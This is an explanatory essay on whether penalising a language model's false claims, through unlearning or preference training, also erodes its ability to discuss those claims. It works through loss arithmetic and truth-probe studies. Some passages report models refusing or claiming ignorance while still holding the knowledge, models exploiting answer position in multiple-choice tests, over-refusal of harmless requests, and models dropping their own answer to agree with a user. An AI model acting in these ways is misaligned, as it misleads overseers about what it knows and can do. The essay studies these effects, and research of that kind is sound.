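# Can suppressing a language model's false assertions also erase its ability to discuss falsehoods?

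## What is the difference between asserting a falsehood and discussing one?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. They learn to do this from enormous collections of human writing, which contain plenty of mistakes, so a model can pick up false claims along with true ones and repeat them to its users. To prevent this, some developers leave misleading text out of the training data, which is called filtering, and many train their models to give accurate answers. Researchers have also tried unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the influence of chosen data, facts or behaviour. But a model used for teaching or fact-checking has to deal with false claims all the time, and like a teacher, it would have trouble correcting a common mistake it could not describe. The question is therefore whether training that stops a model from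 stating a falsehood also damages its ability to talk about that falsehood.

The claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains is a misconception, meaning that it is false and many people believe it. In *Dispelling the Myth*, Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017) put the claim to American volunteers on a research website. Of 3,045 members of the public, 36 per cent accepted it, as did 33 per cent of 598 educators and 14 per cent of 234 people who had taken many neuroscience courses. These people had volunteered for an online brain quiz, so they were not a random sample. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* describes an earlier Brazilian survey, which found that 59 per cent of people with college degrees believed the claim.

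Nobody is sure where the myth that we use only a tenth of our brains began. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* lists possible origins, including a remark by the psychologist William James about how little of our mental resources we use, a misquotation of Albert Einstein, and the idea that neurons make up only a tenth of the brain. Brain scans probably reinforce the myth, because they colour in the regions that matter for a task and viewers can easily conclude that the rest is idle. *Pre-service Science Teachers' Neuroscience Literacy* lists this fallacy beside the myth.

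A language model can do at least six things with this claim:

| Ability | Sample output |
|---|---|
| Assert it | People use only ten per cent of their brains. |
| Recognise it as false | That statement is false. |
| Report who believes it | About a third of the Americans in one online survey accepted it. |
| Explain why it persuades | Brain scans show a few bright patches, so the rest looks idle. |
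| Rebut it | Damage to almost any part of the brain impairs some ability, so nine-tenths of it cannot be spare. |
| Imitate a believer | "Imagine what you could do with the other ninety per cent!" |

Only the output labelled "assert" presents the claim as true in the model's own voice. The other five are discussion, meaning any use of the claim without asserting it. These verbs describe outputs and don't imply that a model holds beliefs. The abilities draw on different information, so a model could correctly label the claim false but be unable to explain who believes it or why. Imitation is harder to classify because the believer's line presupposes the myth and contains no denial. It counts as discussion because of the preceding request, such as one for a scene with a motivational speaker.

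### Using a sentence and mentioning it

Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction between using an expression and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with "Jim went to Paris", where "Jim" refers to a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", where it refers to a word. The entry adds that philosophers disagree about exactly how to draw the line. A writer can also do both at once. The sentence "James thought that we use 'only a small part' of our resources" uses James's words to report his view and also mentions them as his own.

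*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) applies the distinction to online misinformation and hate speech, using pairs of harmful posts and replies that challenge them. In one pair, the post calls the Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeats that phrase to call it inaccurate. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest sequence of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words. Language models of the time often misclassified the replies as misinformation or hate speech.

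Strictly, though, many rebuttals use the words of a falsehood rather than mention them. "It is false that people use only ten per cent of their brains" has no quotation marks and is about brains, not words. It expresses the myth without asserting it. The philosopher Peter Geach (1965) argued in *Assertion* that a proposition can occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and stay the same proposition. He named this the Frege point, after the logician Gottlob Frege. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, C. S. Peirce likewise held that a proposition stays the same whether someone affirms, denies or doubts it. So the rebuttal and the myth share their content as well as their words.

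Geach also noted, more importantly for language models, that ordinary language has no regular sign of assertion, so readers have to infer it from context. Someone who misses the "if" at the start of a clause may take the rest as an assertion. A single verb can also change what a report asserts. "Self-help authors claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains" leaves open whether people do. Replacing "claim" with "have pointed out" makes the sentence assert the myth, and replacing it with "are under the illusion" makes it assert the myth's negation.

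A model can sometimes correct people without repeating the myth. "People use virtually all of their brains" is a good answer for someone who has never heard otherwise, and *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide to correcting misinformation, recommends leaving a myth alone when few people know it. For a myth already in circulation, it recommends giving the fact, stating the myth once, explaining the fallacy, and then giving the fact again. The explanation should cover why the error seemed right, because a bare "this is not true" tends not to be enough. Experiments have mostly failed to support the old worry that repeating a myth to refute it strengthens belief in it. A full rebuttal of the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains therefore needs to state the claim and explain some of its appeal.

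### How a model produces a claim

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To train the model, developers show it existing text and score each prediction with a loss:

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

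If the text reads "People use only ten per cent of their brains" and the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to reduce the loss. Training on a web page that repeats the myth therefore makes the model more likely to produce it. Training on an article that states the myth in order to debunk it has the same effect, at least after words like those the article uses to introduce the myth.

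A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which can include information from earlier tokens. The hidden state at "only" may therefore differ between "People use only" and "It is a myth that people use only". A final step turns the last layer's hidden states into probabilities. The model computes new hidden states for each text, but its weights stay the same. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as truth from the hidden states.

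Pretraining is the first, long stage of training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two replies is better, and training makes replies like the winner more probable and replies like the loser less probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A penalty is any training signal that lowers the probability of a particular output, so preference training penalises the brain myth whenever a losing reply contains it.

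### Four things a model can lose

Suppose a developer penalises the ten-per-cent claim and the model stops making it. That outcome is compatible with any of these losses, alone or in combination:

1. The model no longer asserts the claim.
2. The model no longer discusses it.
3. The model's hidden states no longer carry it, even when the conversation is about brains and myths.
4. The model's weights no longer hold it, so that a developer would have to teach it again from scratch.

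Suppression makes a model produce an output less often, whether or not it still holds the underlying information. Erasure removes the information itself from both the outputs and the hidden states. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, has a similar scale that runs from suppressed behaviour through weakened internal representations to true forgetting. It has no separate level for a model that stops asserting something but can still discuss it. This is understandable, since unlearning usually targets things like private data or dangerous know-how, where silence on the whole subject is fine, but the same silence is a failure when the target is a misconception.

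Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, do distinguish asserting a falsehood from discussing one. They target two political narratives, one of them that NATO expansion forced Russia into war with Ukraine. These are slanted causal stories rather than simple factual errors like the brain myth. A reply counts as reproducing the narrative only if it presents the narrative as a credible explanation, not if it rejects the narrative or clearly sets it in context as misleading. Some of their tests use attributed prompts, which assign the claim to someone else and ask for the logic behind it. They count a refusal to answer as a failure.

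A model can stop asserting a falsehood without losing the ability to discuss it. Take the myth that people use only a small part of their brains. A model may say that people use virtually all of the brain when asked how much they use, then bring up brain scans and William James when asked why so many people think otherwise. Any decent biology teacher does the same, and it doesn't require losing any information about the myth.

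Suppose fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse whenever the ten-per-cent claim comes up. It no longer rebuts the claim or reports who believes it, so it has stopped discussing the claim as well as asserting it. But to refuse at the right times, it must detect the claim across many wordings, so its hidden states must represent at least the topic. It is less certain that they also represent the claim as false, since a refusal needs only the topic. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a small artificial network stopped producing one output but stronger probes still found traces of the information inside. The paper leaves open whether language models behave the same way.

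A model's weights may also retain information that a readout of its hidden states does not recover. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests whether an internal readout can recover an answer that a model does not give. After certain unlearning methods, the readout did no better than on items the model had never known. Yet light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, which suggests that the weights had kept something that fine-tuning could build on. A failed readout is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because another probe might have found more. The work concerns answers that a model withholds or has lost, so it bears only indirectly on misconceptions.

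The fourth loss may be nearly impossible to achieve for a famous myth. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", uses a model retrained without the unwanted data as its standard, and notes that even this model may produce similar outputs if the information survives elsewhere in the data. If every page asserting the ten-per-cent claim about the brain were deleted, the encyclopedia articles and textbooks that debunk it would still teach a model what the claim is.

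### Two expectations

There is a simple argument that a model trained not to assert a myth must still be able to recognise it. A developer can penalise only a limited number of wordings. If the trained model also avoids saying "humans tap a tenth of their grey matter", a wording absent from its training examples, then its hidden states must still encode that sentence as the same false claim. The model therefore keeps much of what it needs to report and rebut the myth.

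*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers some mathematical support for this picture. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into output. If the decoder becomes insensitive to a piece of information, very little of it may show in the output, but the amount in the hidden states depends only on the backbone and stays above zero. However, the paper's examples are facts about invented authors and hazardous biology rather than misconceptions, and training that changes the backbone could presumably reduce the amount that remains. The argument from recognition also has a gap, because a model can learn to answer "virtually all of it" without representing the myth, just as a child who has never heard the myth can give that answer.

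The opposite expectation rests on the fact that a model uses the same weights to assert a falsehood and to discuss it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, write that ordinary next-token prediction "inherently entangles the model's ability to generate and its ability to understand". A penalty on the brain myth lowers the probability of "ten" after "People use only". But "Many people believe that people use only ten per cent of their brains" contains the same token after the same three words. Unless the earlier words change the hidden states enough, the penalty also lowers the probability of "ten" in this report of the belief. Geach's point makes this worse, because the text contains no assertion sign for the penalty to target.

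Wang and colleagues did find some spillover, though with toxic text rather than false claims. They trained a small model further on Reddit posts and penalised the clearly toxic sentences. Its perplexity on harmless Reddit text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, was 17.91, against 17.41 for a model trained on the same kind of posts without the penalty. On general text, both scored 10.83. The penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting a related kind of writing, but these results don't show whether it got worse at discussing toxicity. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee damage. A model can produce both French and English from the same weights without mixing them up, because the context indicates which to use.

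The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the argument from recognition is about what remains in the model's hidden states and weights, while the argument from shared machinery is mostly about its output. Both would be confirmed if a model stopped discussing the ten-per-cent myth but its hidden states still represented it.

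## What does a training penalty on a false statement change?

A penalty on the ten-per-cent claim acts on scores. In its final step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token) = e^(that token's logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and they add up to one. If one token's logit falls and the others stay the same, every other token becomes more probable.

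Suppose a model asked "How much of their brains do people use?" gives "ten per cent" a probability of 0.6, "all" 0.3 and "half" 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and each answer counts as one token for simplicity. A training step moves each logit in proportion to the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes with that logit. With the ordinary loss, −log p, a step of size one raises the logit of the training answer by 1 − p and lowers every other logit by that answer's probability. Another training example with the answer "ten per cent" would therefore add 0.4 to its logit and subtract 0.3 from the logit for "all" and 0.1 from the logit for "half".

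### Five penalties

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves, and falsehoods had nothing to do with it. Their unlikelihood loss is

loss = −log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the unwanted token. The probability changes with its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p), and the loss changes with the probability at a rate of 1/(1 − p). Multiplied together, these give p. A unit step therefore lowers the logit of "ten per cent" by 0.6. It also raises "all" by 0.45 and "half" by 0.15, in proportion to their probabilities. After softmax, the three answers stand at about 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13.

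Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Its loss is log p, where p is the probability the model gives the false answer, so training makes that answer less likely. The logit of "ten per cent" falls by 1 − p, or 0.4, while "all" rises by 0.3 and "half" by 0.1. Their probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

Neither loss contains information about which answer is true. "All" gained the most only because it was already the second most likely answer. If "half" had started at 0.3 and "all" at 0.1, the same unlikelihood step would have made "half" the leading answer, at 0.51.

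Gradient difference adds something to preserve. Unlearning researchers call the examples they push a model away from the forget set, and the examples they try to protect the retain set. The loss combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = log p(forget answer) − λ log p(retain answer)

The number λ sets the weight of the retain set. If λ is 1 and the retain set includes the correct answer to the brain question, the two parts together lower the logit of "ten per cent" by 1.0, raise that of "all" by 1.0 and leave that of "half" unchanged. Retain examples usually concern other questions, though, in which case they don't directly raise the logit of "all".

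Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular form of preference training that works on pairs of replies. Its loss compares the model with a frozen copy from before training:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(winner's p ÷ its old p) − log(loser's p ÷ its old p)])

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and β controls how sensitive the loss is to the gap between the two replies. When the replies are single tokens, a step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount, β(1 − a), where a is the current value of the σ term. At the start, a is 0.5. As training separates the two replies, a approaches 1 and these changes shrink toward zero.

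Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO without a winner. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for unlearning, where a developer may know what a model should not say and have no better reply to offer. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + (p ÷ old p)^β). Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2p^β ÷ (p^β + (old p)^β)

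The weight starts at 1, so the first NPO step is identical to a gradient ascent step. The weight then shrinks as the model stops producing the answer.

| Penalty | "Ten per cent", "all" and "half" after one unit step | Downward push on the logit of "ten per cent" once its probability is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.36, 0.51, 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference (retaining "all", λ = 1) | 0.19, 0.72, 0.09 | 1.00 |
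| NPO (β = 1) | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DPO ("all" as winner, β = 1) | 0.38, 0.52, 0.10 | 0.005 |

### A penalty that never lets up

In the last column of the table, "ten per cent" has a probability of only 0.01, so the job is nearly done. Unlikelihood loss barely pushes that probability down any further, but gradient ascent pushes harder than it did at the start. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the tokens that a model has already stopped producing dominate the update. Log p also has no lower limit, so moving the weights further can always improve the score, and all the model's other outputs depend on those weights.

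Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They proved that gradient ascent moves a simple logistic model's weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a related proof that gradient ascent drives values towards infinity inside transformers, the design behind most language models.

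Collapse is easy to see in practice, although the standard tests involve invented people rather than misconceptions. The TOFU benchmark consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. A developer trains a model on all of them and then tries to remove some. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 5 per cent of the authors from a Llama 2 model, its general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a smaller model and asked it what one author's parents did for a living. It just repeated the word "always", which received a perfect score for forgetting on the usual automatic metrics. A model in this state would no longer assert the brain myth, but it also couldn't discuss the myth or anything else.

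NPO's protection depends on β. At a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.03 when β is 1 but 0.79 when β is 0.1, which is close to gradient ascent. NPO and gradient ascent become identical as β approaches zero. Another remedy, from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, multiplies each token's term by a power of its own probability. If the power is 1 and training treats this multiplier as fixed, the push becomes p(1 − p), or about 0.01 at the same probability, so this modified gradient ascent behaves much like unlikelihood loss.

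Retain examples also help. Zhang and colleagues expected a heavier retain loss to protect general ability, and it did. They were surprised that raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, measured by how closely the model resembled one never trained on the removed authors. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again. They guess that the retain examples preserve sentence templates while NPO removes the particular facts. A model that keeps its templates can at least form a sentence about who believes a myth, but it also needs the content to put in that sentence.

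### How a penalty reaches reports of the claim

In the three-answer example, each logit could move freely. In a real model, the logit of "ten" is the dot product of two lists of numbers, which the model computes by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. One list is the hidden state at that point in the text, and the other is the output weights for the token "ten", which are the same in every context. So when a penalty on "ten" after "People use only" changes those weights, it also changes the logit of "ten" after "Many people believe that people use only".

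For example, suppose the hidden states in the assertion and the report both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. (It would be 1 if they pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles.) A penalty on the assertion changes the output weights along the assertion's hidden state, so lowering the logit there by 0.6 takes a change of length 0.6. The same change lowers the logit in the report by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, four-fifths as much, even though no training example contained the report.

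A weight change can lower the assertion's logit without affecting the report's if it is at right angles to the report's hidden state. Because the two hidden states have a dot product of 0.8, the assertion's hidden state has a component of only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in that direction. Lowering the assertion's logit by 0.6 therefore takes a change of length 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0, instead of the 0.6 needed without this constraint. If the dot product were 0.99, the length would be about 4.3. If the hidden states were identical, any weight change that suppressed the assertion would also suppress the report.

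The penalty alone doesn't move the weights in this safer direction, because its gradient always points along the assertion's hidden state. But if the retain set includes reports such as "Many people believe that people use only ten per cent of their brains", ordinary training on them raises "ten" again as the penalty lowers it. Together, the two can produce a change of −1.67 times the assertion's hidden state plus 1.33 times the report's, which lowers "ten" by 0.6 in the assertion and leaves it unchanged in the report.

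Protecting reports does not necessarily protect other discussion. In a film script where a motivational speaker is about to name the figure, the hidden state might have a dot product of 0.8 with the assertion and 0.5 with the report. The plain penalty would then lower "ten" in the script by 0.48. The change that spares reports would lower it by 0.67, which is more than the assertion loses. If real hidden states behave like this, a developer who wants a model to report, explain, rebut and imitate a myth needs retain examples of all four.

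Real training also changes the earlier layers, and with them the hidden states. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a more general formula. For a small step, the change in a model's log-probabilities in one context is approximately the product of the loss's push in the training context, a measure of similarity between the two contexts, and an adjustment that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The similarity is again a kind of dot product, but between gradients for the whole network, so it depends on how far the two contexts use the same weights. In the paper's first demonstration, training a network on a handwritten 4 made it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, since the two look alike, and hardly affected its reading of dissimilar digits.

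*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Reporting a myth resembles asserting it in much the same way. The spread of a penalty could also explain why Wang and colleagues found slightly worse predictions of harmless Reddit text after applying unlikelihood loss to toxic sentences.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* measured the overlap directly on the TOFU benchmark, by taking the dot product of the unlearning gradient with the gradient for performance on other facts. Under gradient ascent, the damage to other facts closely tracked the removal of the target in both size and timing, and it was greatest in the layers nearest the input. All the existing objectives the paper examined caused some damage. The experiment did not measure the effect on discussion of the penalised fact itself,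 which presumably overlaps with that fact more than other facts do.

Makovska and Fletcher tried to make a model unlearn political narratives. Their forget sets contained only answers to prompts that asked for the narrative directly, so any change in the model's answers to attributed prompts must have spread from that training.

### Where the removed probability goes

Penalising an answer lowers its probability, and softmax redistributes that probability among the other answers. Ren and Sutherland found that most of it goes to the answer that was already most probable, which they call the squeezing effect. The effect is strongest when the penalised answer was improbable to begin with.

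The brain question shows why. Suppose "ten per cent" starts at 0.01, "all" at 0.70 and "half" at 0.29. Gradient ascent raises the logit of every other answer by that answer's own probability, so the logit of "all" rises most. After one unit step, "ten per cent" falls to about 0.002, "all" rises to 0.78 and "half" falls to 0.22. Nearly all of the gain for "all" comes from "half", which was not penalised. In the earlier example, where "ten per cent" began as the most likely answer, "half" gained a little. So a developer who penalises a long list of myths, including many that the model rarely states, may mostly be making the model more likely to give whatever answer it already tended to give. That is welcome if the usual answer is true, but less so if it is another mistake or a refusal.

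*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the extreme form of squeezing with softmax alone, without a language model. It proposes shrinking the update whenever the rejected reply is already unlikely.

To look for squeezing in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 pairs of replies and tracked many replies that were not in the training data, including paraphrases of the winners and losers. During DPO, the losing replies became less probable, and so did their paraphrases, though more slowly. A penalty on one wording of a myth may therefore also reduce other wordings. But the winning replies and their paraphrases became less probable too. The lost probability went to the model's top choice at each token, and the total log-probability of those choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

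To fix this, they trained the model on both the winning and the losing replies before starting DPO, so that the losing replies were no longer improbable when DPO penalized them. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT judged the resulting replies better than the standard ones 69 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 60 per cent of the time. For a misconception, this method would mean teaching the model to assert the myth before teaching it not to.

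In the three-answer example, DPO always raises the winner's probability. In practice, the winner's probability often falls along with the loser's, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They explain it by the change in the hidden state, which training also moves towards the winner's output weights and away from the loser's. If the two tokens have similar output weights, these two shifts mostly cancel, and the remainder can point towards a third token.

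Training a model to prefer one token over another can raise the probability of a third token that means the opposite of the preferred one. In one experiment, researchers used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and trained the model to favour "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In another experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In more than 70 per cent of the training pairs, the model was learning to favour one refusal over a very similar one.

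These experiments did not involve misconceptions, but they suggest a risk in training a model to prefer a rebuttal to the myth it rebuts. "It is a myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains" contains almost all of the losing reply. Shared wording may not be the problem, however. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement, but a score based on the overlap between the replies' hidden states did. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. The risk of pairing a myth with its rebuttal therefore depends on how differently the model represents the two, as does the spread of a penalty.

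Later work has mostly extended these findings. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both replies to zero, and *SPS* (2026) finds squeezing in reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that training pairs with related meanings interfere with one another, which it calls semantic spillover. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points to a cause in the directions where the loss curves sharply, because negative updates make errors grow fastest there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for this family of methods.

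When unlearning makes a sentence less probable, the lost probability often goes to a paraphrase. *ReLearn* (2025) observed that after NPO, a model's former second choice of token could become its first. In an example Li and colleagues give from TOFU, a model answered before unlearning that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English." The researchers also found that the original model's most probable answers were the closest in meaning to the target, and that both gradient ascent and NPO at first made those answers more probable. A penalty on "ten per cent" could likewise leave a model saying "10%" or "about a tenth".

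Li and colleagues respond by penalising the model's most confident alternatives along with the target. In a one-billion-parameter model, this scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, compared with 0.58 for NPO. The broader penalty makes sense for a private fact, where any informative answer is a leak, but it could backfire badly for a misconception. In the first brain example, the model's most confident alternative to "ten per cent" is "all", so the penalty would make the true answer less likely.

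The one-step arithmetic above establishes the direction of the first update, but the result of a full training run has to be measured. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) accepts that a single negative update shifts probability towards the answers a model already favours, but argues that this need not predict a whole run. The model changes as it trains, and retain examples or winning replies also affect its updates.

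### Why a reward can teach withholding

A reward scheme can also penalise false statements. Suppose a grader gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. If a model has confidence c in its best answer, its expected score for giving that answer is c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3. This is negative when c is below 0.75, so abstaining then has the higher expected score.

If the model's confidence in "ten per cent" is 0.6, answering is worth −0.6 points on average, so the model does better to stay silent. With a milder penalty of −1, the threshold for answering would be 0.5, and the same model would do better to state the myth. Changing the penalty from −1 to −3 therefore suppresses the false assertion without erasing anything, since the model's confidence is still 0.6 and "ten per cent" is still its best guess.

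Further training may not teach the model the correct answer, even though that answer earns a point and abstaining earns nothing, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model actually produces. In its standard form, it changes the logit of each option by the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose the model states the myth, "ten per cent", 60 per cent of the time, abstains 39 per cent of the time and gives the correct answer, "all", 1 per cent of the time. With a three-point penalty for the myth, the average reward is −1.79. The logit for abstaining then rises by 0.39 × 1.79, or about 0.70, while the logit for "all" rises by 0.01 × 2.79, or about 0.03. Abstaining is reinforced about 25 times as strongly, although it earns a lower reward. By the time the model has stopped stating the myth, it may say "all" too rarely for training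 to reinforce that answer.

Training a model directly to say "I don't know" can have a similar result. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology rather than misconceptions. A model trained to refuse such questions often did so, yet it still scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions testing the same knowledge, which they describe as masked knowledge. To catch refusals that don't last, they asked each refused question a second time and counted how often the model refused again.

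The researchers also found that several models trained with gradient ascent appeared to admit ignorance because they had learned to favor an option's position in a multiple-choice test. These models often chose "I don't know" when it was added as an option, and kept choosing it after the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the option's position varied at random, the models chose it about as often as chance would predict.

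A model that learns to abstain on the brain question can also start abstaining on questions about who believes the myth and why, through the same mechanism that spreads the effects of any other penalty. If training also included those questions and gave a point for each correct answer, abstaining would forfeit the chance to earn that point.

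## Do models represent whether a claim is true apart from what they say?

A penalty on false assertions acts on a model's replies, so the replies are a poor guide to what the penalty left unchanged inside the model. A model that no longer says people use only ten per cent of their brains may still have hidden states that distinguish that claim from true ones. Researchers use truth probes to look for this difference.

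### Building a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built probes for four Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. Their procedure is typical:

1. Collect labelled statements. One of their sets has 1,594 sentences about cities, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France.") and half false.
2. Run each sentence through the model and save the hidden state at one layer, at the final full stop. By then the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.
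3. Train a linear classifier on 70 per cent of the sentences. It learns a list of weights, w, and computes the probability that a sentence is true as σ(w · h), where h is the hidden state minus the average hidden state. A dot product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining sentences, and then on other topics and kinds of sentence.

Researchers call w a truth direction because true and false sentences separate along it. A quicker way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the false sentences from that of the true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that accuracy peaked in the models' middle layers.

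The usual measure of a probe's success is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gives 0.

A truth probe gives one number per sentence, so it cannot show what the sentence is about. The brain myth and a false sentence about Paris might receive the same score. To discuss a falsehood, a model needs the content to report who believes it and the truth value to rebut it. The researcher supplies the content by typing the sentence in, so a successful probe shows that the model's hidden states separate the myth from a fact once somebody has stated it. It does not show whether the model could bring up the myth unprompted.

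### Early probes and the trouble with "not"

Burns and colleagues (2023) used logical consistency to extract truth signals from hidden states without labels, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. In the same year, Azaria and Mitchell trained a nonlinear classifier on labelled statements. Marks and Tegmark then presented evidence that a single linear direction in the space of hidden states is enough to separate true statements from false ones, and that it carries over between topics. Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted hidden states along such directions while a model was answering, which they called inference-time intervention. The model's answers became more truthful, which suggested that models had information that was missing from their answers. Other researchers documented cases where a probe of the hidden states disagreed with the model's answer,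 and found that the probe was often better calibrated when the model was unsure.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) then found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues saw the same failure in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained there on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means they labeled nearly every sentence incorrectly. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would make the same errors. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well. The model seems to compute the truth of the whole sentence only after several layers, with early probes picking up something cruder.

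A probe might also respond to how common or plausible a sentence is. This would be hard to notice with most facts, because true sentences tend to be common, but misconceptions could reveal it because they are common and false. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a useful control in Marks and Tegmark's collection, a set of non-factual text labelled by whether a token is likely under the model. If a probe trained on that set separates true from false statements as well as the original probe does, plausibility could explain the original result.

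Probes are also sensitive to the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. A prompt that attributes the claim to someone, such as "Some commentators claim that...", might also shift the direction, but they did not test one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, suggest why truth probes work in some settings and fail in others. They built sets of true and false statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on every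 kind of example performed well on all of them. So the model has a general truth direction, but a probe trained only on factual statements may not find it.

In one test that comes close to imitation, they put true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and counted the true ones as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods. Under this labelling, a probe would have scored near 0 if it followed only literal truth and near 1 if it followed the user's expectations. Probes trained on ordinary statements again scored around 0.55, which fits neither pattern. A truth probe's score may therefore be hard to interpret when a model speaks as a believer in the brain myth.

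### When the hidden states do better than the answer

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the gap between a model's hidden states and its answers. It measures knowledge of a question as the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal states does better on this measure than every score computed from its output probabilities.

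One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. With two correct answers and four incorrect ones, there were eight pairs to rank:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 |
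| Linear probe on the hidden state | 8 of 8 |

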